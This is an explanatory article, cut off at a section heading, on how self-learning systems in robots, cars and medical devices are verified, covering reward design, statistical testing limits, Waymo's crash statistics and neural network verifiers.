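# Verifying self-learning systems in transport, medicine and industry, and systems that certify their own decisions

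## What self-learning systems are and when their verification matters

A self-learning system is a machine or program that learns its behaviour from data or by trial and error, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Engineers now build such systems into cars, aircraft, medical devices and factory equipment, where a wrong action can injure people. Verification means showing that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have verified ordinary software for decades, but many of their methods depend on rules that one person wrote and another can read.

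In June 2020, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) began VeryHuman, a four-year project with nearly 1.3 million euros from the federal research ministry. Its researchers wanted a two-legged robot to learn to walk, with mathematical grounds for trusting the result. In *Very Human*, the project's announcement, Kückens (2020) wrote that the problem of verifying self-learning algorithms extends to many areas of AI and "becomes critical wherever the system's actions could cause danger". He compared the robot to a self-driving car that learns in simulation how to use its brake, while a physical model determines when it must stop.

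### How these systems learn

Many self-learning systems use a neural network, which is a long formula containing thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image or the angle of each joint in a leg. The formula multiplies and adds them in successive layers to produce other numbers, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Training changes the weights and usually leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

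In supervised learning, people supply examples labeled with the right answer, such as images marked as showing a pedestrian or not. An algorithm then gradually adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on those examples. The US National Academies point out in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that the error rarely reaches zero, and that even zero error in training would not guarantee correct results on images that arrive after release.

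Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it the right answers. The system acts, often in a simulator, and receives a number called a reward after each action. The algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward, which produces a policy, a mapping from what the system senses to what it does next. Someone has to define the reward, which is harder than it sounds for walking. On the *VeryHuman* project page, DFKI lists some candidates (head above shoulders, shoulders above waist, various physical criteria for balance) but doubts that they really specify walking.

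### What VeryHuman attempted and what it achieved

DFKI planned to describe good walking in precise mathematical statements and use them both to produce the reward and as the basis for proofs.

Harnack, Lüth and colleagues (2023), in *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking*, carried out the reward half on a "compass walker", a simulated pair of straight legs joined at the hip. Two angles and two angular velocities describe its state. The signs of these four values divide the possible states into sixteen regions, and steady walking passes through only four of them, in a fixed order. The reward was +1 for entering this cycle or keeping to it and −1 for leaving it or going round the wrong way. With this reward, controllers learned to walk a given distance about twice as fast as with a reward for distance alone, and about five times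 as fast when the team added a reward for forward motion.

DFKI claimed much more in its press release at the end of the project, *Synergizing sub-symbolic and symbolic AI*. It said that its models allow the robot "to mathematically verify its decisions" and reported that its humanoid, RH5, had walked at up to 0.43 metres a second. A reader could easily infer that the robot had learned to walk and could prove its steps safe.

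According to the project's final report, *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis* (Boukheddimi and Lüth, 2024), the robot's speed of 0.43 metres a second came from conventional motion planning and control, with external cameras tracking its posture. The full robot walked under a learned policy only in simulation, where the team trained 4,096 copies in parallel for about 20 minutes and then tested the result on 100 copies on flat ground. The nine reward terms for that run include matching a commanded speed and avoiding collisions, but not the sixteen-region description. Boukheddimi and Lüth concede that RH5's learned behaviour was still "vergleichsweise instabil" (comparatively unstable). The machine-checked proof they report concerns a pendulum that a conventional controller keeps upright.

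### The basic terms, on a pendulum

The pendulum is a modest result, but it contains every part of a verification argument. A weight sits on a rod, and a motor at the pivot has to hold the rod upright. The motor is too weak to do so from every position. The controller measures the angle and the speed and applies a torque in proportion to how far they are from the target. For the motion, in a standard form:

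m l² θ″ = −m g l sin θ − b θ′ + u, with |u| ≤ u_max

Here θ is the angle from the hanging position, m the mass, l the length of the rod, g gravity, b friction and u the motor's torque. This equation is the *environment model*, the mathematical description of the controlled object and its surroundings that a proof relies on. The controller and pendulum form a *closed loop*, since the torque moves the rod and the rod's new angle changes the torque. A torque that looks sensible at one instant can still lead to a fall two seconds later, so a proof has to cover the whole loop over time rather than the controller alone.

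A *safety property* is a precise statement that something dangerous never happens. For the pendulum, it might be that the rod, starting anywhere within a given region, never leaves the states from which the controller can hold it upright. *Verification* means showing that the closed loop has this property. *Validation* means checking whether the property was the right one to require. If a technician has to reach into the space where the rod stands, the upright rod may hurt her, and a correct proof that it stays balanced will not reveal this danger.

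Even a simple property is easy to write down incorrectly. To illustrate their notation, Boukheddimi and Lüth give a formula stating that an unpowered pendulum with friction, whatever its starting angle, hangs exactly straight down from some finite time onward. As printed, the formula is false. If the model pendulum starts perfectly balanced upright, it stays there, and if it starts from any other raised position, it gets ever closer to rest without fully reaching it. They presumably meant that a pendulum not perfectly balanced upright eventually comes arbitrarily close to rest, which is true but requires a different formula.

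A *sound method* never classifies an unsafe system as safe, provided its assumptions hold. The DFKI team derived a condition that identifies starting states from which the controller is guaranteed to succeed without exceeding the motor's limit. In 10,000 simulations from randomly chosen starts, no start that met the condition failed. A few starts that did not meet it would also have succeeded, so the condition errs on the side of rejection, as expected of a sound method. Simulations alone can't establish soundness, so the team also proved the condition correct with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches.

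A safety proof applies to a real system only if its assumptions hold for that system. The compass walker has no knees, so its swinging foot can pass through the floor, and Harnack and colleagues disregard this in their simulation. A proof for that model would cover a walker whose feet can pass through the floor. Measurements would be needed to establish how well it applies to RH5.

### Why a reward is not a guarantee

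DFKI also used reinforcement learning to train a controller for a pendulum with a weak motor. On real hardware, the controller swung the rod up and recovered from disturbances. This demonstration supports the claim that the controller usually works, but no theorem guarantees it, even though the controller was trained towards the same upright position that the conventional controller provably maintains.

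A well-chosen reward doesn't close this gap, because a system can learn to earn a high reward and still sometimes behave unsafely. The compass walker, for example, lost 10 points for a fall and earned 1 for each metre covered by the end of a ten-second trial. If a controller falls once in a thousand trials, the penalty lowers its average score by a hundredth of a point per trial, and it loses a little more for the distance it fails to cover. Walking two or three centimetres further in the other 999 trials more than makes up for both losses. A larger penalty increases the distance needed to make up for a fall, but no finite penalty makes falling impossible, and the training algorithm may in any case stop at a policy that is good but not optimal.

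The experiments also hint that a reward works differently from a specification. Harnack and colleagues repeated each training set-up 15 times, changing only the random seed. Even under their most consistent reward, the best walking distance varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.74 metres. Combining two rewards also gave better results than using either alone, although a stable gait always moves the hip forward and follows the four-region cycle, which makes the two rewards logically redundant for a walker that already walks well. A redundant clause adds nothing to a specification, but a redundant reward can still change the result because rewards steer a search, and their effect depends on the path the search takes.

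The symbolic description could still help with safety by serving as the model for a proof about the finished controller. Harnack and colleagues name this as a next step, which they had not yet taken.

### Why ordinary software checks say little about a network

Conventional assurance of critical software leans on reading the code, tracing it to requirements and measuring how much of it the tests have exercised.

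Reading the code is the first method to fail on a neural network. The program that runs the network is short and often readable, a few loops that multiply and add, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights. A reviewer who sees that weight number 48,211 is 0.037 cannot tell whether that value is right. The National Academies conclude that engineers cannot inspect the inside of a large network to find its errors or the situations that its training missed.

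Tracing means linking every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Developers of airborne software do this under a standard called DO-178C. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), tracing fails for a trained network because the training process and the weights replace source code, and no requirements document specifies either. The paper also cites non-deterministic behaviour as a cause, which seems too broad, since a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. Tracing fails because an auditor cannot match a requirement such as "brake for pedestrians" to any particular weight or group of weights.

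Code coverage is the share of a program's statements and branches that the tests have run. It is informative for hand-written software because an unexecuted branch may contain a rule that nobody has tested. In a neural network, a single input runs nearly every line of code. Coverage can reach 100 per cent after a handful of images, and it would be just as high if all the weights were random numbers.

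These checks are still useful for the hand-written code around the network, such as loops and sensor drivers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts that they don't cover the learned part. Its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that existing practice has no assurance requirements for learning from data. No single replacement has appeared. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports a review of certification approaches in which formal proof, monitoring during operation and design restrictions each met only some of the objectives. In *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies that apply mathematical proof to learned systems. They found that the methods have difficulty with large networks and that few studies had validated them in the real world.

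### Systems that stop learning and systems that go on

In many self-learning systems, training ends before release. The DFKI team updated RH5's simulated walking policy 1,500 times and then tested the result. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, so engineers examine the same system that goes into service. Other systems learn after deployment, so their weights change during use.

The FAA wants separate assurance methods for "learned" and "learning" AI. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the agency as saying that assurance for a learned system can be part of design and validation. A learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. A proof about the system's weights doesn't automatically still hold after further learning changes them.

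Joints still wear and road markings still change after the weights are frozen, so an environment model that fitted at release may fit badly three years later. The system could correct for that by learning in service, but the proof would then have to be revisited.

### When verification becomes critical

A bad film recommendation wastes someone's evening, so a film recommender doesn't need a formal proof. Verification matters more when the possible harm is severe, when the action can't be undone, or when a person has no time to step in.

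Severity is the most familiar of them. The National Academies define safety risk by how often harm occurs and how bad it is, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent moderate injury can both warrant attention. Reversibility and time to intervene affect both frequency and severity, because they determine how many faults cause injuries and how far an injury progresses before someone stops it.

The walking robot RH5 is two metres tall and weighs 62.5 kilograms. In the laboratory, the team hung it from a gantry crane with the chain slightly slack, so that it could walk on its own legs but not crash to the floor. An unproven controller was acceptable there because the crane made a stumble harmless. In a hospital corridor, without the crane, the same controller would need to be verified first, because a fall could injure someone.

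In transport, people often have too little time to intervene. Some cars let the driver look away from the road but require her to take over when the system alerts her. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car covers 30 metres every second. If the driver needs four seconds to look up, grasp the situation and start braking, the car travels 120 metres in that time, so her presence is a weak argument for trusting an unverified steering policy.

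Many actions in medicine are irreversible. If learned software set the beam of a radiation therapy machine too high, switching the machine off would limit the dose but could not remove what the patient had already absorbed. Software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray can also contribute to a death, but a doctor normally has time to look at the image before anyone acts on it. The possible harm may be equally grave, but the argument for requiring proof before each use is much stronger for the beam because its effect cannot be undone.

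Boukheddimi and Lüth's industrial example is a robot arm that learns its movements from recorded patterns and works alongside people. They would want to prove that the arm never hits a worker. An arm moving at two metres a second covers the last half metre to a worker in a quarter of a second, too quickly for a colleague to reach the emergency stop.

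## Setting the safety target and working out whether testing can meet it

Nobody could prove that a robot arm will never collide with a worker, because a worker can walk into an arm that is standing still. Similarly, a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't stop one of them from swerving into it, and only a parked car avoids such situations altogether. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore requires a car never to cause a crash, rather than never to be in one. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), was developed at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and turns the legal duty of care into formulas. RSS begins with five everyday rules, such as not hitting the car ahead from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where the view is blocked.

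### A following distance with a proof

Suppose the car ahead brakes as hard as it plausibly can. The car behind needs time to respond, and in the worst case it is still speeding up during that time. Then it brakes, perhaps more gently, until it stops. RSS counts the gap as safe if the two cars don't touch even then:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response, b is the braking the rear car is sure to achieve, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the rear car can also use that space.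 If the total is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The required distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. A driver who leaves the customary two-second gap is only 40 metres behind, which is too close by this standard.

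To extend the argument from one emergency to a whole journey, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking at b or harder within the response time, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it stays there while the gap is unsafe. A car that starts from a safe gap and follows this rule reaches either another safe gap or a standstill without touching the car ahead, and the argument then repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a machine-checked proof for motion along the lane, made with KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that the DFKI team used for its pendulum.

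Every number in the formula is an assumption. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, it no longer travels the 25 metres it would have needed to brake, and the safe gap rises to 81.5 metres. A car following at 56.5 metres would hit it at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. If worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 2 m/s², the safe gap is 117 metres. A crash in either case would not contradict the theorem, which covers only front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less and rear cars that brake at 4 m/s² or more.

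Assuming the worst every time would lengthen the gaps between cars and reduce traffic flow. With cars five metres long, a lane moving at 20 m/s carries about 1,170 cars an hour at gaps of 56.5 metres, but only about 830 at gaps of 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the parameters. Someone has to decide how much risk from freak stops is worth accepting for the sake of traffic flow, and no proof can settle that question.

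### Properties that resist exact statement

The formula assumes that the gap and the speeds are known. In a self-learning car, a neural network may have to estimate them from camera images, and it also has to detect pedestrians. The requirement to recognise every pedestrian is harder to specify formally than a following distance, because the specification would have to define which of all possible images contain a pedestrian.

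*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) assumes a function f that gives the right answer for every image x, so a network N must satisfy N(x) = f(x). Networks are trained largely because nobody can write f down. In practice, f consists of the labels that people gave to the images somebody happened to collect, and people disagree about labels. For example, they may disagree about whether to count a person when only a sleeve shows from behind a van, or when the camera sees a reflection in a shop window.

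Engineers sometimes prove a narrower property instead, for example that slight changes in brightness never alter the network's answer for a given image. This property is exact and can be proved for some networks, but it is much weaker, since a network that misses a certain pedestrian at every brightness still satisfies it.

The alternative is to drop "every" and set an error rate. Bensalem and colleagues weight each mistake by how often its input occurs in service:

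error rate = Σ (probability of meeting input x) × (1 if N(x) ≠ f(x), otherwise 0)

They point out that this equals the probability of failure on demand, which safety engineers already use. But it depends on where the car drives. The same weights can give a low error rate in Phoenix and a high one in a city with snow.

Some requirements go wrong because nobody foresees the case. On 8 May 2026, a driverless taxi from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at an intersection when a police officer signalled it to. Then passing traffic hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the taxi rolled forward into a collision, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises the company's filing with the US road-safety regulator. An exact rule for obeying an officer's signals has to state how long a signal stays in force after the officer disappears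 from view.

### Choosing a tolerable rate

When a safety requirement is stated as a rate, someone has to choose the number. The National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates, and note that this level depends on the setting. People may tolerate more risk on a military flight than on a commercial flight in the same aircraft, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than airline passengers would today.

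Safety standards turn such judgements into grades called integrity levels. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, has four. For a function that works continuously, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter than the one before. For a function that acts only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits failures per demand, from fewer than 1 in 10 at level 1 to fewer than 1 in 10,000 at level 4. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need level 1 and electronic flight controls level 4.

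For hardware, engineers can estimate these rates from how often parts wear out or break. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards mostly prescribe how carefully developers must specify, write and test it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a car with no hardware faults or programming errors "can still crash into everyone" if its driving decisions are bad. Bad decisions are the main worry with a self-learning system, and the grade alone provides no way to measure them, so developers have to rely on testing.

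### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent upper bound on p, look for the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean trials support the claim "at most about three failures per thousand", because a system worse than that would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests. The same rule works for hours of operation:

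| Integrity level (continuous use) | Dangerous failures allowed | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence, one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| 2 | fewer than 1 in 1 million hours | 342 years |
| 3 | fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | 3,420 years |
| 4 | fewer than 1 in 100 million hours | 34,200 years |

The target for aviation's most critical functions is stricter, at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing by testing that a function meets it would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

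Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want self-driving cars to cause no more than one death per billion hours of driving. They put the necessary test drive at 30 billion miles, which is a billion hours at 30 miles an hour. That is too low, because a system that fails once in a billion hours on average has a 37 per cent chance of getting through the first billion without a failure, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence. For 95 per cent confidence, the cars would need to drive 90 billion miles without causing a death.

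Matching human drivers is a more modest goal. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that they are probably no worse than the average driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to do this. If one death occurred, the 3 in the rule would become about 4.7 and the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

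### Butler and Finelli's argument and the replies to it

Butler and Finelli of NASA generalised the point in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They argued that no practical amount of testing can confirm a failure rate between one in ten million and one in a billion hours. Running many copies at once shortens the test only in proportion to their number, so finishing the aviation test in a year would take 342,000 copies. Developers could plot how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs and extend the curve, but the extension would reach too far beyond the data to be trusted. Butler and Finelli did not claim that such software must be unsafe.

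Simulation can cover billions of miles cheaply, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a simulator checked against reality for one driving policy may be wrong for another. Suppose a revised policy has a one in 100 million chance of making an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include that confusion, because the old policy never provoked it. The objection is strongest for other people's reactions. The physics of braking on wet asphalt is the same under any policy, so a simulator checked once remains useful for that.

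Testers can also stage dangerous situations. If a car meets a sudden close cut-in once in 10,000 hours, it would take 30 million hours on the road to meet 3,000 of them. Staging 3,000 cut-ins without a crash bounds the failure rate at one per thousand cut-ins, so cut-ins should cause at most one crash in ten million hours of driving. The method covers only the hazards testers have identified, and it needs a reliable figure for how often each one occurs. Developers can also tune a car to the test scenarios. Counting near misses instead of crashes has a similar weakness, because rare disasters may not begin the way common near misses do.

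Another reply is that nobody starts from total ignorance. Suppose assessors have examined the design and are 90 per cent sure that the system never fails, and give the remaining 10 per cent to a rate of one failure per million hours. After three million hours without a failure, Bayes' rule reduces that 10 per cent to about 0.55 per cent, and the expected failure rate falls to 5.5 in a billion hours. The rule of three, which uses no prior opinion, allows up to 1,000 in a billion after the same hours. However, nearly all of the improvement comes from the initial 90 per cent, which did not come from testing. For a short, carefully checked program, it can be reasonable to assign some probability to its never failing. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this carries over to machine learning, where failures are too easy to find.

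The most ambitious reply, from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, is to use independent sensing systems, which they claim could be validated with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The figure is easy to reconstruct for two systems. If they fail independently, and each fails in at most one hour in 31,600, both fail in the same hour at most about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that each system meets its limit takes about 95,000 hours without a failure.

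This works only if the two channels fail independently. If low sun or fog causes just 1 per cent of one channel's failures and blinds the other at the same moment, joint failures become about 300 times as frequent as the target allows. Butler and Finelli had already raised this objection to redundant software. Confirming by testing that joint failures occur only once in a billion hours would take billions of hours of observation. Engineers can support the assumption of independence with physical reasoning about the design, such as the fact that low sun doesn't affect radar. This reasoning is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the channels fail together.

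### The record of a driverless fleet

Road fleets have now exceeded the distances that looked daunting in 2016. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. That is 95 per cent fewer, or 55 fewer crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. There were also 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury, a difference of 841.

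The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, and for crashes with any injury it adds an allowance for the estimated 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police. Waymo (2026) calls the data "unequivocal" and says that at least 841 people avoided injuries. It would be fairer to call 841 an estimate, since it is the difference between a count and a modelled figure for human drivers. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the 82 per cent reduction would shrink to roughly 74 per cent, which is still large.

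Waymo publishes 95 per cent confidence intervals as error bars on its charts, and they can be roughly checked using the crash counts. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the human rate predicts, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies about three crashes against an expected 58. The exact Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent. The interval for injury crashes, with about 185 observed, is narrower, at about three percentage points either side of 82 per cent. Both ranges treat the human benchmark as exact and cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. Misclassification could also change the result, since counting two more crashes as serious would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 per cent.

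The main results have some outside support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, analysed about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The IIHS also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* rightly cautions that the IIHS sample is smaller and older, so it does not verify the percentages for the full 271 million miles.

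Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) relays several objections. One is that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year. This matters less than it seems, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group. A rate based on three crashes is about equally uncertain however many miles humans drive. A better objection is that the comparison group includes old cars and distracted drivers. Some of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from good automatic emergency braking, which human drivers could have too. The record can be used to estimate what would happen if these taxis replaced today's average driving, but it doesn't show how they compare with an alert driver in a new car.

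Waymo's record also does not establish a fatality rate. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure required a record without deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo taxi, fell into the road and died when another car hit him. The taxi would not be to blame under the RSS rule, but Waymo's fleet statistics count the crash because they include crashes regardless of fault.

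The aviation target of one in a billion hours is even further off. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles an hour, the upper end of the interval for serious crashes is one in about 1.5 million hours, which is about 650 times the target rate.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, contains practically no snow and can't adjust for the time of day. Its surface-street figures therefore couldn't have been used to predict the problems that led California's Department of Motor Vehicles to ban Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the ban followed repeated incursions into active construction zones, which the department called "an imminent hazard to public safety".

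### What an update does to the record

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system. Waymo's record goes back to 2019, and its software has changed many times since then. In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles with two generations of its driving system, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other traffic officers' hand signals. AutoSpies reports that the company had already begun sending out the hand-signal update in mid-September. After that, the fleet was running software that had not been used for any of the 271 million miles.

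Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strict view that testing has to start again from zero after a change to a single line of the planning software. Suppose Waymo released a new version every six weeks. Its fleet added about 3.9 million miles a week between March and June 2026, so each version would cover about 23 million. If a version had no serious crashes in that time, the upper limit on its rate under the rule of three would be 0.13 per million miles, only about 39 per cent below the human benchmark. Injury crashes are common enough to show a change sooner. At its usual rate, the fleet has about 16 in six weeks, and a doubling to 32 would stand out. Waymo could therefore notice fairly soon if an update made ordinary driving worse, but it might take years to detect a new and rare kind of fatal crash.

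The strict view goes too far if engineers can show that a change affects only part of the car's behaviour. A correction to how the car responds to officers probably doesn't affect how it merges on motorways, so the old miles still count for merging. This is harder to show for a retrained network than for hand-written rules, because new training may shift every weight a little. It is harder still for a system that learns after deployment.

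### A proposal to certify by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026) propose in *Bounding the Black Box* that regulators set an acceptable failure probability before a system is released, and that developers show by sampling that the system meets it. The regulator would also specify a range of conditions, such as glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. The developer would then take images that the network classifies correctly, alter each one at random within that range, and record how much confidence the network places in its strongest wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the curve's tail gives an estimate of how often the network would choose a wrong answer. The method averages these estimates over many images and adds a margin for sampling error, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality. It needs no access to the network's weights, so an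 outside body could repeat the test after every update.

The division of labour is sensible: society chooses the tolerable failure rate in public, engineers measure the system's rate, and anyone with access to the system can try to refute the result. The difficulty is measuring very low rates. Levy and Perl illustrate their method on an automatic braking system with a target of one failure in a billion hours, but report no measured failure rate for a real system. Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, samples for 99 per cent confidence that an estimate lies within one in a billion of the true rate. Testing that many images at a billion a second would take 73 years. If no failures occur, about 4.6 billion trials are enough to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion.

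Fitting a bell curve is a short cut, because a few thousand samples can determine the curve's shape and hence its tail. But any claim about one-in-a-billion events then depends on the assumption that the curve still fits where there are no data, the kind of extrapolation Butler and Finelli warned against. In one check on a language model, where the values did not follow a bell curve, the estimate was within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure. Levy and Perl count this as accurate, and for many purposes it is, but the error is more than a million times larger than a probability of one in a billion.

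A more basic problem is that the procedure starts from images that the network already gets right. If a network overlooks people in wheelchairs under perfect conditions, those images never enter the sample, and the failure isn't counted. The method measures whether the answer stays the same under disturbance, but for a braking system, the authority would need to know how often the car fails to see someone.

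Test conditions also have to resemble those in service. Levy and Perl accept that their result no longer holds if conditions move outside the agreed range. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, rely on a similar condition for policies learned by trial and error. They run a policy many times to identify, with a chosen confidence, the states from which it breaks a safety rule more often than a set limit. They assume that the runs during training are representative of those after release, and they call this assumption "trivial". It may be trivial in mathematics, but it is the part most likely to fail on a road, because other drivers adapt to the new car and roadworks change the streets.

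For modest targets, the sampling itself is quite practical. At a tolerance of one in a thousand, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.3 million samples, which a computer can process in hours. This tolerance could suit software that flags suspicious X-rays for a doctor to review, provided the developer samples real patients' images and, from the start, counts the suspicious ones the software misses.

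## Proving a trained network safe before it is used

Even a billion test images leave some inputs untested, and a network may fail on one of them. A proof can cover every input in a range, because a trained network is a formula whose output mathematicians can often bound without trying each input. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and a forbidden output, and a program called a verifier then tries to show that no input in the set produces that output.

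### A proof by hand

Most networks that verifiers handle contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the output y must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the formula. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

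The bound is loose because interval arithmetic allows both hidden units to reach 1 together. But h₁ is positive only when x₁ is larger than x₂, and h₂ only when x₂ is larger, so at most one of them can be above zero. Splitting the inputs into two cases therefore gives a tighter bound. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is zero and y equals h₁, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ is zero and y is again at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1, and two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

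### Search, bounds and splitting

Solver-based methods express the network as equations, add the condition y > 1.5, which would violate the property, and search for inputs that satisfy everything. If there are none, the property holds. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, giving zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard software solves these quickly. But the number of possible combinations of states doubles with each ReLU, so 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

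*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive units by postponing the choice between the two states. The program temporarily lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch step by step. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when the same unit has needed five repairs. In tests on aircraft networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

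Bound propagation encloses each ReLU between straight lines instead. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. In the example, this gives:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so one pass proves the property without any splitting. Interval arithmetic loses this cancellation because it bounds each unit separately, even though both depend on the same inputs. The result is unusually good here, but in deeper networks the gaps between the ReLUs and the lines that bound them add up from layer to layer, and the final bound may be too loose to be useful.

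Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier bounds the output, and if the bound isn't good enough, it splits the problem and bounds each part. It can split on the state of a unit or on the range of an input. Halving the range of x₁ in the example lowers even the interval bound to 1.5 on each half, which is just enough.

A verifier can return three verdicts. "The output is at most 1.5" is *proved*. "The output is at most 0.9" is *violated*, because the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives an output of 1. A property is *undecided* if the bounds are too loose or time runs out, as happened with interval arithmetic on the unsplit problem. An undecided property may be true or false, so a developer can't count it as a pass or a failure.

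Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so faster computers won't remove the undecided cases. Their proof translates 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if any term is true and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up n clauses can output n only if some assignment satisfies them all. (Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that quickly decided every property of every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no program can do that.

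Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a proof that none exists may have to cover a huge number of cases.

### How large the networks can be

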